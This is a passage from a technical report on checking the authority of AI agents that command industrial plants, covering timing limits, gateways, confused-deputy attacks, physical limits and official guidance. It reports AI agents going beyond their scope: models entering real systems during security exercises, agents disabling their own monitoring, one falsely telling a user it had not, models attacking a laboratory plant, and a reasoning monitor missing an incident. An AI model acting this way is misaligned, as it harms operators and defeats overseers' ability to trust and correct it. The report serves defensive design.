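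| TT2 | 500 ms | Operator commands | 1% |
| TT3 | 100 ms | Slow automatic interactions | 5% |
| TT4 | 20 ms | Fast automatic interactions | 25% |
| TT5 | 10 ms | Releases and status changes | 50% |
| TT6 | 3 ms | Trips and blocking signals | 167% |

An agent that changes a setpoint or asks to open a breaker is doing an operator's job, so the TT2 limit is the natural comparison. Even a 50 ms check would use only a tenth of it. For a protective trip, the 5 ms check exceeds the limit, and Sharif's 1.87 ms would use more than half of it.

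The 2007 edition of IEC 62351-6, the security standard for the power industry's fastest messages, recommended RSA signatures. Verifying one took several milliseconds, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Protection messages had to arrive within 3 ms, and measurements of current and voltage arrived every 0.25 ms. The 2020 edition recommended MACs instead. In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025), verifying a MAC on a simulated substation device took 0.38 ms on average and 0.64 ms at most.

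The gain in speed weakened the proof of identity. Tefek and colleagues point out that the devices in a group share one key, so any of them can create a valid MAC in another's name. The MAC shows that a message came from somewhere in the group, but an authority check must establish which agent sent it and on whose behalf.

Inner control loops face a similar time limit. Das warns against putting a network round trip inside a task that repeats every 10 ms. A 5 ms check would use half of each cycle, and one slow reply would make the PLC miss its deadline. The check would also add little, because the loop runs a program that engineers loaded rather than acting for an agent, and its setpoint has already passed the check. Morrison and Whiteside consider the check misplaced if it can stall a time-critical loop.

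### Ranges approved in advance

Some agents make small corrections too slowly to belong in the inner loop but too often for a full evaluation each time. Das would let the first stage approve ranges in advance, which suits these corrections. For example, an approval could let the agent set PC-12 anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5 bar until 18:00, in remote mode and through one named sink. The sink would still check each write, but locally, without calling the first stage again. A request would go back for full evaluation if it named a different device or a value outside the range, or if the mode or revocation epoch had changed.

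Such a range also lets the agent continue through a short network fault. If a revocation can't reach the sink, the range stays valid until 18:00, so its end time acts as the age limit for revocation data. At ten writes a minute, a revoked agent could make up to 4,800 writes in an eight-hour range. Limiting ranges to 15 minutes would cut that to 150, but a 15-minute outage would then stop a legitimate agent.

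Morrison and Whiteside's Adjust class serves a similar purpose, because it covers changes within limits that the plant has already approved. Where the plant doesn't require approval for each change, the class saves a person's time, but it saves little computing time because each write still needs a full envelope and proof of a new log entry. Batching log entries would reduce the processing time per entry. Das and colleagues cut the time to sign and store a report from 4.35 ms to about 0.005 ms by processing 4,096 reports together. But an agent that writes ten times a minute would take almost seven hours to fill such a batch, and under Morrison and Whiteside's rules it couldn't send any of those commands until the log had accepted them. Batching would suit records of outcomes better, because no command has to wait for them.

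Tefek and colleagues also do the heavy computation early, for messages between substation devices. The sender lists the messages it may soon need, combines their hashes into a tree and sends the root in advance with a MAC. When a fault occurs, it sends the actual message with a few hashes that link it to the root. The receiver can verify these in microseconds. The method works well for messages with few possible contents, such as "breaker open" and "breaker closed". It could also suit an agent that can choose only among eleven pressure values, from 7.5 to 8.5 bar in steps of 0.1 bar.

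### Redundant gateways and single-use approvals

Plants often install a second gateway so that a failure of the first doesn't stop operations. Sharif requires the second to take over within 100 ms. This conflicts with single-use approvals, because both gateways need a record of which approvals have been used.

If gateway A fails just after using an approval for breaker Q7, and gateway B takes over without A's record of that use, the agent can use the same approval again. Morrison and Whiteside's rule of one evaluation point per asset prevents this, but a plant that followed it literally would lose the benefit of the second gateway.

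A shared record would solve the problem, but it could also block commands more often. If A had to wait for B to save each record before sending the command, a failure of either gateway would block every approved command. If each gateway were out of service 0.1% of the time, approved commands would be blocked about 0.2% of the time, twice as often as with one gateway. If the record were kept in three places, A could send the command once it was saved in two. Any two places checked later would include at least one showing that the approval had been used, and the plant could lose one copy without stopping.

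The plant could also address each approval to one gateway. Schrock's format already names the system that should evaluate an approval, so A and B could have different names there. After a takeover, B would refuse an approval addressed to A, and the engineer would sign a new one. Each of Das's authorities similarly names a single sink. The gateways would need no shared record, and the extra signature would add little work, because a retry after an unknown outcome needs a new approval anyway. Morrison and Whiteside would have to relax their rule to allow this approach.

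Morrison and Whiteside recommend approval for Adjust commands but don't require it. If a plant omits it, replay protection depends on the gateway's memory of recent nonces. If B doesn't have A's list of those nonces, an attacker could replay a recent setpoint command to B. B could wait 30 seconds for earlier messages to expire, as it would after a restart, but that would exceed Sharif's 100 ms limit. The limit matters most in a design that sends safety traffic through the gateway. If safety functions stay outside the check, a 30-second pause would block at most about five of an agent's routine writes, assuming they are evenly spaced.

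### Denial of control

An attacker could stop a legitimate agent by cutting off revocation updates until the stored list passes its age limit and the agent's authority can no longer be verified. This could take a day with a 24-hour limit, during which staff might notice and repair the connection, but would take at most five minutes with a five-minute limit. A short limit therefore protects better against a revoked agent but makes a legitimate one easier to stop.

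Forged messages can also overload the gateway. In Sharif's list of checks, the gateway verifies the passport's signature before checking the expiry date, the revocation list or the nonce. Rejecting a forged passport would take about 0.9 ms, so around 1,100 forged messages a second would fully occupy one processor core. At the speed Tefek and colleagues measured, fewer than 400 a second would be enough. Doing the faster checks first would help against crude attacks, and Sharif's own revocation example describes rejecting a revoked agent before verifying any signature.

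Sharif also recommends limiting the rate of messages. The gateway should count a message against an agent's allowance only after verifying the signature, because otherwise an attacker could use up the agent's ten writes a minute by sending invalid messages in its name. The gateway could limit unverified messages by counting them per network connection.

A false revocation would stop an agent for longer. Sharif makes revocation permanent, so an attacker who obtained the certificate authority's key, or tricked an operator into revoking the wrong agent, would force the plant to issue a new passport. Until then, the plant could rely on the emergency override for an hour at most.

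Refusals also happen without an attacker. Malik and colleagues report that their system wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. At that rate, an agent sending ten valid write commands a minute would have about 43 refused each day. Staff who see that many might not notice when an attack causes a few more, so a plant should look for sudden increases in refusals and changes in the reasons given.

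Morrison and Whiteside's remedy is to store keys and revocation data, but this data begins to age if an attack leads the plant to isolate itself. As the data passes its age limits, the plant's agents may stop one after another while staff are busy with the attack. When a plant rehearses isolation, it should let the data pass these limits so that operators learn which agents stop first and practise taking over their work.

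## What harm can an agent with valid authority still do?

An agent that stays within its grant can damage a plant without having any command refused. Morrison and Whiteside concede that a valid envelope "proves authority, not intent", and that a compromised agent can issue any command its grant covers. Narrow grants, human approval and the audit record limit the damage and help investigators trace it, but Morrison and Whiteside say none of these prevents a first harmful action within the grant.

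Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, put the problem as a formula. Somebody who manipulates an authorised agent succeeds when

R(α) = Valid and α ∉ I

where α is the action, R is the access check and I is the set of actions that the agent's owner actually wants. The evaluation point can compute R but not I, because nobody has written I down in full. A supervisor who lets an agent set PC-12 anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5 bar may not have thought to exclude 8.4 bar for the one product that spoils above 8.2.

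### Four causes of the same command

Suppose the agent raises PC-12 to 8.4 bar and ruins that product. Any of these could be the cause:

- A hijacked agent: an attacker controls its software or has copied its key, and wants the damage.
- A misled agent: it works as designed but follows an instruction that somebody planted in a work order.
- A mistaken agent: it misreads the process. If the pressure sensor has drifted low, a higher setpoint looks like a sensible correction. A drifting sensor also defeated the agents in the Swedish kiln test.
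- An overreaching agent: it pursues its task further than the supervisor wanted, for example by raising output at the expense of quality.

The evaluation point receives the same bytes and the same valid evidence in all four cases, but the remedies differ. For example, revoking a stolen key doesn't fix a faulty sensor. Unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker looks for gaps between the plant's limits.

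Morrison and Whiteside write that their measures guarantee attribution, but the audit record may not show which of the four happened. After a hijacking, the record lists an agent whose key the attacker used and a supervisor who did nothing wrong. An investigator would also need the sensor readings and documents that the agent used, so a plant could log hashes of them with each command.

### The confused deputy

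The misled agent is a new version of a problem that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

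The compiler had the right to change that file even though the user did not. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, without being able to keep them separate. Blocking particular file names would have meant changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare first let programs select which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

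Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, which both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

The envelope has a similar advantage because each command must name a principal and a grant. For example, an agent might work for both the shift supervisor and an outside contractor. If it cites the contractor's grant when acting on the contractor's request, the evaluation point will refuse any command outside that grant.

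This depends on the agent citing the right grant. A programmer can fix in advance which capability the compiler uses for each file, but a language model reads the supervisor's instruction and the contractor's ticket as one stream of text and then chooses its action. If the ticket contains a false claim that the supervisor wants 8.4 bar, the agent may cite the supervisor's valid grant.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that information can influence an agent's decision without granting authority. A work order could identify a leaking valve without giving the agent permission to open it. Their survey includes ToolFence, a system that checks where sensitive values in an agent's request came from. A plant gateway could similarly accept a setpoint from the recipe database but refuse the same number from a ticket. Software outside the model would have to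 track each value's origin, because a misled model may report it wrongly.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which limits how untrusted input can affect trusted data. Applying this property strictly would stop a maintenance agent from doing much, since most of its work begins with an untrusted ticket. A workable compromise is to let the ticket determine which action the agent takes from a set engineers have already defined, but not the values it uses.

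### Agents that go further than anyone asked

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real third-party systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't state which systems were in scope. Anthropic found two recurring problems: "biased reasoning", in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness", in which a model was willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of its task.

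Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Control networks rely on a similar assumption when they let anything that can reach a device command it. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the exercise with more clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A clear refusal from an evaluation point might therefore discourage such a model from looking for another route.

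Claude Mythos 5 responded less to evidence that the systems were real. Its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. In a later replication, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The replication was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

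These incidents do not predict how agents will behave in industrial plants. The models had instructions to attack a target, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. The models also had no authority over the systems they entered, so a check like Morrison and Whiteside's could have refused them for that reason.

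The incidents do show that an agent can be wrong about whether its actions are real. This matters because engineers test plant agents on simulators, as Yokogawa did for Fadhili. If a test agent reaches the live gateway by mistake, the plant shouldn't depend on the agent to notice. Engineers can give test agents separate keys that the live evaluation point rejects.

The incidents in OpenAI's October 2026 report are closer to ordinary work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes one agent that was told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. It also describes an agent that was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not.

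Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to OpenAI, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Two incidents are too few to establish how common the behaviour is.

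Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to copy the settings of boiler 1 to boiler 2, and the grant covers all of boiler 2's settings. Boiler 2's temperature alarm is set lower because its pump is older. The agent copies everything, including boiler 1's higher alarm limit, and the grant permits each write. To prevent this, the plant could leave alarm limits and monitoring settings out of ordinary grants and classify changes to them as State-change, so that each change needs a person's approval.

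An agent may also forget instructions during a long assignment. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, although training improved this. A plant agent may run for weeks. If the supervisor wants it to leave PC-12 alone until a batch ends, revoking the grant is safer than relying on the agent to remember an instruction.

The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence of what it is doing. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. A check based on pressures, levels and flows doesn't have this weakness, because it can ignore the agent's reasons.

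### How permitted changes add up

Morrison and Whiteside's draft doesn't require the evaluation point to store earlier values. If a plant doesn't require approval for Adjust commands, an agent can therefore make many small changes, each with a valid envelope, without anyone assessing their total effect.

A plant could add three limits to the permitted range. In this invented example, a person last approved 8.0 bar for PC-12, and the agent may set it between 7.5 and 8.5 bar:

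- Step: no write may change the setpoint by more than 0.1 bar.
- Drift: the setpoint may not move more than 0.3 bar from the last value that a person approved.
- Travel: all changes in one shift, added together regardless of direction, may not exceed 5 bar.

| Sequence of writes | Range | Step | Drift | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump from 8.0 to 8.5 bar | Allows | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
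| Five steps of 0.1 bar, from 8.0 to 8.5 | Allows | Allows | Refuses the fourth | Allows |
| Alternating between 8.0 and 8.1 bar, ten writes a minute | Allows | Allows | Allows | Refuses after 50 writes, or five minutes |
| Three steps to 8.3 bar, while another setpoint reduces cooling | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The alternating sequence can wear out a valve without ever taking the pressure far from normal. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reproduced this kind of damage on a simulated plant with three water tanks. A compromised controller opened and closed a valve rapidly while the water level stayed within its normal bounds, so a check on the level alone would have missed the attack. A monitor stopped it by preventing the valve from both opening and closing within any ten-second period.

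Engineers could base a travel limit on the life of the equipment. If an on-off valve can operate 100,000 times and should last ten years, the limit would be about 27 operations a day. The plant should count operations per valve, because a separate allowance for each agent would let two agents wear the valve out twice as fast.

Simultaneous requests could defeat such a count, just as they could single-use approvals. Bounded Agents, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, uses an agent's history and budget to reject prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee depends on the system deciding requests one at a time.

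A travel limit lets a hijacker block legitimate corrections by using up the allowance. The plant therefore needs a way to operate without the agent for the rest of the shift. None of the three limits catches the last sequence in the table, because the danger comes from combining two setpoints that are each acceptable alone.

### Rules that depend on the state of the plant

To catch such combinations, a check needs data on what the rest of the plant is doing. *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* (McLaughlin, 2013) describes a mechanism for this called C2. It restricts what operators and controllers can do with machinery, because compromising one computer or account often gives an attacker unrestricted use of it. C2's policies are stateful because the safe use of a device depends on its mechanical limits and on the behaviour of nearby devices. In tests on six representative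 control systems, the policy checks added less than 3.5% overhead and introduced no new unsafe behaviour.

Rejecting a legitimate but slightly wrong command outright could itself make the process unsafe, so C2 also takes measures to prevent this. If an operator asks for 101% of the maximum cooling during an upset, for example, doing nothing would probably be worse than supplying 100%.

A check can drop an unacceptable command, change it to the nearest acceptable value, or substitute a safe command prepared in advance. Changing the value is a poor fit for a system that relies on proof of authority. If an engineer approved 101% and the gateway sends 100%, nobody has approved the command it sends, and a sink like Das's would reject it as a substitution. It would be cleaner to refuse an agent's request, return the permitted range and let the agent ask again. If the process can't wait, the PLC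 should make the correction.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* uses substitution, with a monitor between the controller and the equipment that suppresses commands that break a rule and inserts safe ones. The paper proves that the monitor leaves compliant command sequences unchanged and that everything it lets through complies with the rule.

These proofs don't show that the engineers chose the right rule. In one test, the rule for the first controller kept two pumps off when its own tank was full. The compromised controller obeyed this rule but ignored requests from a second controller to close a valve, and the second tank overflowed. The monitor prevented the overflow only after the researchers added a rule that the valve must close in the same cycle as every such request.

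### Calculating the effect of a command on a power grid

Etigowni, Tian and colleagues, in *CPAC* (2016), went further by predicting what a command would do to a whole power grid. They were concerned with careless operators and malicious insiders, who, like an agent with a valid grant, already have permission to send commands. CPAC passes each request through four layers and denies it at the first failure:

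1. The physical layer checks that the variable is writable and the new value is in its legal range.
2. The access layer checks that this user may change this variable.
3. The information-flow layer looks for indirect access. For example, someone who may not see a generator's output could infer it from the temperature.
4. The context layer considers the time, the user's location, current events such as a failed generator, and the user's earlier requests.

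A model of the grid determines which values are safe. The administrator writes a general rule, such as keeping the current on every line below 90% of its capacity, and CPAC works out what each operator may do under present conditions. For a small change from a stable state, it uses the approximation

Δx = −fₓ⁻¹ fᵤ Δu

Here Δu is the requested change in setpoints and Δx is the resulting change in the grid's voltages and phase angles. The matrices fₓ and fᵤ describe how the grid's equations respond to changes in its state and in its setpoints. A similar formula gives the change in measured quantities such as line current. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 A, so its limit under the rule is 900 A. It now carries 810 A. If, according to the model, each extra megawatt from a generator adds 6 A, the operator may add at most (900 − 810) ÷ 6 = 15 MW.

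CPAC recalculates the permitted range whenever the grid changes, including when another operator acts. A fixed range in an agent's grant can't reflect these changes. In one of CPAC's examples, one operator, Alice, sets a generator to −150, which limits another, Bob, to settings between about −300 and 300. If a certain breaker is open, some of Alice's settings leave Bob with only one permitted value.

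Etigowni and colleagues built a prototype with real PLCs and tested the method on a model of the Polish grid with more than 2,700 buses (the points where lines and generators connect). The analysis took less than 150 ms, which is fast enough for operator commands but not for protective equipment. They also claim that CPAC would have prevented the 2011 blackout in California, Arizona and Mexico by denying the mistaken opening of a breaker, but their detailed case study is a simplified four-bus emulation, which does not fully support that claim.

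The approximation becomes less accurate for large changes, and a wrong model could permit a dangerous command or deny a useful one. CPAC also depends on the computers of the energy management system it runs on being secure, so it could restrain a hijacked agent that sends requests to that system, but not an attacker who controls the system itself.

### Authority that shrinks in unfamiliar conditions

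Even an accurate model doesn't show whether the agent can handle present conditions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for trusting it no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed. Its example is a trading agent evaluated in calm markets. In a severe disruption, the agent might face lower limits, need approval for each trade or be restricted to making recommendations.

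The same approach would suit an agent that engineers tested only while a boiler ran between 40% and 80% of full load. Those tests give little reason to trust its setpoint changes during start-up, so the evaluation point could allow it only to read and advise during that period. This restriction helps most with a mistaken agent, because it removes authority before anyone has identified a mistake.

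Kaul and colleagues would let the owner write such expectations into a signed set of rules. Their AgentBound system combines those rules with the agent's permissions and a description of what the action changes, including whether anyone can reverse it. The most restrictive judgment applies, so an approval under the owner's rules can't widen the agent's permissions. The design leaves prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent reads) out of scope, even though its threat model includes an attacker who manipulates the agent's inputs. The owner's rules could still stop an agent that obeys planted text, but only if the owner had anticipated the harmful action.

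### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. A small monitor selects which one commands the equipment. The complex controller runs the process as long as the simple one could still recover from whatever happens next. If the process gets too close to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

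The main design problem is deciding when to switch. Suppose a tank overflows at 5.00 m and the inlet can raise the level by at most 0.02 m per second. The monitor checks the level every second, the simple controller needs 15 seconds to close the inlet valve, and the level sensor may be wrong by 0.05 m. The latest safe switching point is

5.00 − 0.02 × (1 + 15) − 0.05 = 4.63 m

Below 4.63 m, the agent can operate the inlet valve freely. At that level, the simple controller closes the valve, and the tank doesn't overflow even in the worst case. Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the figures in the calculation, without having to predict the agent's decisions.

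In many plants, the existing PLC program with a set of conservative default setpoints could serve as the simple controller. The takeover wouldn't need an envelope, because the plant's own logic starts it. The simple controller acts earlier than an SIS and, where possible, keeps the process running at lower performance. An operator should decide when the agent may resume, because if control switched back automatically, the two controllers could keep alternating.

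### What each check can catch

The table shows how much each check would reduce the harm from the four kinds of agent. This assessment is based on the designs, not on test results.

| Check | Hijacked agent | Misled agent | Mistaken agent | Overreaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing where a value came from | Little, if the attacker can use a trusted source | Strongly | No | Little |
| Range and step limits | Limit each change | Limit each change | Limit each change | Limit each change |
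| Drift and travel limits | Strongly for slow or repeated changes | Partly | Strongly, if the errors accumulate | Strongly for slow or repeated changes |
| Rules based on plant state | Strongly for hazards in the rules | Strongly for hazards in the rules | Only with sound measurements | Strongly for hazards in the rules |
| Less authority in untested conditions | Partly | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
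| Simplex | Strongly for modelled hazards | Strongly for modelled hazards | Only with sound measurements | Strongly for modelled hazards |

Drift limits can help with a faulty sensor even when the fault goes undetected. If a pressure reading slowly falls below the true value, the agent may keep raising the setpoint to compensate. Once the setpoint has risen by 0.3 bar, the evaluation point refuses further increases, and a person has to check what is happening. State-based rules and Simplex need a separate measurement for any hazard that a wrong reading could hide.

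An agent can waste energy, reduce quality or follow the wrong production plan while the equipment stays well within its limits, so physical checks don't catch this harm. Plant operators can detect some of it by comparing energy use and product tests with earlier results, but usually only after the loss has begun.

All of these checks fail if the agent can change them. The agent's grants should therefore not let it change the limits, the plant model, the default setpoints or the PLC program. If an agent has to propose new controller code, a separate component can examine the code before it runs. McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues (2014) designed the Trusted Safety Verifier for this purpose. It relies on as little trusted code as possible and prevents a controller from running any new program that hasn't passed its physical safety checks.

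## What evidence and which rules support building such a check?

Researchers have run prototypes of the physical checks described above, but there is less evidence for the authority check. Morrison and Whiteside knew of no interoperable implementation of their envelope as of August 2026, and their draft does not yet settle how to encode it. The available evidence comes from code for some of its parts, a related system at Microsoft, and a laboratory test of how easily AI models can attack a plant network.

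### Code for the parts

The best-tested parts are the grant and approval formats from Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol. The company reports that the JavaScript, Python and Go versions of its software agree on 193 conformance vectors in 17 groups. A conformance vector is a fixed input and the result correct software must produce. For example, if the input is a grant for breaker Q8 and a command for Q7, the software must refuse the command because it names the wrong asset.

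An approval depends on a digest that every program must compute identically, so it is worth testing that implementations in different programming languages agree. By default, JavaScript writes the number 8.0 as "8" and Python writes it as "8.0". Without a strict rule for formatting numbers, the two implementations would compute different digests for the same setpoint, and one would reject a genuine approval.

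But one team wrote all three versions, so the same misunderstanding may affect all of them. If the team had forgotten that a grant must name the agent, all three would accept any agent, and the vectors probably wouldn't test for that. A fourth version, in Rust, is better evidence because its author is outside the company. It passes only a subset of the vectors, and Morrison and Whiteside don't say how large a subset.

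Vectors like these test how software evaluates evidence, which is only part of what an evaluation point does. They don't show whether a gateway maps a register to the right device or what it does when a PLC doesn't reply. They also wouldn't reveal that a gateway loses its record of used approvals in a power cut unless the test included one.

Morrison and Whiteside ask for an independent implementation. It would be most informative if one team wrote the agent's software and another wrote the evaluation point, without sharing code. The test should include commands that the evaluation point has to refuse, since an evaluation point that accepted everything would pass a test of only valid commands.

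### A working system at Microsoft

The closest deployed system is the one that Malik and colleagues described in July 2026, which controls what AI agents may do in Microsoft's data-centre networks. It checks each request against five layers of permission:

| Layer | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Access to the platform | The sender must belong to a certain security group |
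| Tool | Which services an agent may use | The agent may use the network map but not the device proxy |
| Function | Which operations it may perform | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values it may send | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod" |
| Execution context | When and how widely it may act | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

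The system first validates a combined identity made up of a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity and details such as the incident number. It then works through the layers, any of which can deny the request, and denies whatever the rules don't mention. An agent can never do more than the person who delegated the task, and its own rules usually allow it less.

This resembles the principal and grant in the envelope, except that the person must have an active session. Malik and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation because agents also handle incidents after hours. A signed grant would let an agent continue through the night, but a plant would have to decide whether to allow that when fewer people are on duty.

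Agents at Microsoft can't write to network devices. They can read from them through a proxy, and an agent that finds a remedy hands the work to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Configuration changes need extra access, which lasts at most eight hours. Production writes need approval from several parties for each operation, and agents aren't allowed to start that process.

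Malik and colleagues justify the last rule by arguing that software with unpredictable behaviour should never authorise its own high-risk actions. The rule is stricter than that argument requires, because asking for approval is different from giving it, but it also prevents agents from flooding reviewers with requests. In the factory example, the agent would tell the duty engineer that the standby pump needed isolating, and the engineer would decide whether to request that Q7 be opened.

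Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks, recorded no unauthorised writes, and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain higher privileges. These results are good, but the absence of unauthorised writes is weak evidence of how well the system would separate good writes from bad ones, because the rules bar agents from writing to devices. The count also excludes any permitted writes that caused harm. Even if the 47 attempts were a fair sample, the true failure rate for blocking them could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

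The scale is also unclear. Malik and colleagues report thousands of operations a day in their summary but 450 agent operations a day in their results table. The higher figure may include steps within playbooks.

They found that most denials came from the parameter layer, which catches requests that use a permitted function with an unsuitable value. Morrison and Whiteside's grant has no such layer. Agents also regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because they imagined capabilities they didn't have. Plant operators should therefore expect out-of-scope requests from honest agents and not treat each one as an attack.

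Managing network devices only partly resembles controlling a plant. The stakes are high because a bad change can spread and cut off a whole region, and a proxy stands between the agent and the equipment, much as a gateway would in a plant. But engineers can often restore a router's earlier configuration, which is impossible with a spoiled batch. Microsoft also runs both the agents and the identity service, and the design needs fresh tokens from that service. It has not had to work through a three-month isolation or with another vendor's Modbus controller. The playbooks are probably the easiest part to copy, since an industrial equivalent could be a PLC sequence such as "switch to tank B".

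### What AI models did in a laboratory plant

On 6 October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from a test in which AI models attacked an isolated laboratory plant. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the subnetwork boundaries but no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems, and they achieved all eight objectives. In the run with the best-known timing, the first actions in the control zone came little more than 16 minutes after the perimeter breach.

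InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that people approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect in Booz Allen's test. The test therefore shows that the models could find and carry out the steps of an attack, but not that they would attack a plant unprompted. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* adds that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, didn't name the models, and needs others to replicate the work. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it benefits if plant operators worry about such attacks.

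The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. The controllers executed commands from a sender with no authority to give them, which supports the basic case for an authority check. This also suggests changing the default passwords as a cheaper first step.

The most important finding for the placement of a check is that one SCADA gateway held live, authenticated sessions to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. If a plant put its evaluation point only on the agents' route, an attacker who took over such a gateway could command all 14 devices without going through the check. Stronger authentication between the gateway and the PLCs wouldn't prevent this, because the commands would still come from the genuine gateway.

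Moving the evaluation point between the SCADA gateway and the PLCs would put it on this route, but it would also have to examine operators' commands, because otherwise the attacker's writes would pass as an operator's. A plant that doesn't want to apply the full check to its operators could at least limit what each gateway session may write, since few gateways need permission to change every register on every PLC.

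The model also generated a note that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. It took over the control-room display in the test, but Eurasia Review points out that nobody showed a real operator being deceived by false measurements. Even so, an engineer who looks at the HMI before approving a breaker operation may be looking at a screen the attacker controls, and therefore needs at least one reading that doesn't pass through the SCADA gateway.

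Firewalls, network segmentation and endpoint protection slowed the models or blocked particular actions. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start, which is the kind of protection that a physical key on a breaker provides. But the models often found another method. An evaluation point that accepts revocation data up to an hour old could still be accepting a stolen key after a 16-minute attack had finished.

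Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Help Net Security cites a May report by the security firm Dragos about an intruder who used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached those systems.

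### What official guidance asks for

Several government recommendations support building a command-authority check, although governments have not asked plants for one by that name. The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial systems, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre), advises plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines. Requiring human approval for State-change actions would meet much of the first recommendation, though Adjust actions could still run without a person. An envelope that names the agent would satisfy the second.

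Other parts of the guidance offer less support for building such a check. Its preferred designs push data out of the plant to an AI system, with no persistent access back in. An agent that sends commands needs a route into the plant, which an evaluation point makes safer but does not remove. The guidance also says plant operators should consider whether an established technology would meet the need before adopting AI. An ordinary control program may be enough for a boiler that only has to follow demand, in which case there would be no agent to authorise.

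The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly designed for office IT. This leaves a gap for something like the envelope, but the agencies don't propose a format to fill it.

Most of the newer American guidance concerns zero trust, an approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network and verifies each user, device and communication rather than trusting them by location. This conflicts with the habit of obeying any command that arrives on the control network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other departments and agencies, warns that applying IT methods wholesale to industrial systems is neither reasonable nor feasible. Plants can't tolerate much interruption, their equipment lasts for decades, and many devices keep few logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish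 Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*, the guide recommends compensating controls, such as closer monitoring and strict access policies, where modern security features won't fit. A gateway in front of an old PLC is one such control.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed with an information sheet on 8 October 2026, mainly for defence and national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the announcement set no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the NSA calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications, and warns that adding AI to industrial systems creates new attack surfaces. Continuous verification supports checking every command, but verifying an agent's identity doesn't establish that a supervisor wanted the pressure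 set to 8 bar.

The US standards institute NIST is revising SP 800-82, its main guide for industrial security. On 21 September it announced a draft of the fourth revision (*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2026). Comments are open until 30 November, and the text may still change. The draft adds guidelines on applying zero trust and on protecting system management functions, which matters for the engineering workstations that load PLC programs.

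An authority check would compete with much other work. MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* reports that the Pentagon's zero-trust guidance for industrial systems lists 105 activities and outcomes, 84 of them minimum targets. Agencies that haven't finished the basics may reasonably give the check a low priority.

### Matching the check to existing requirements

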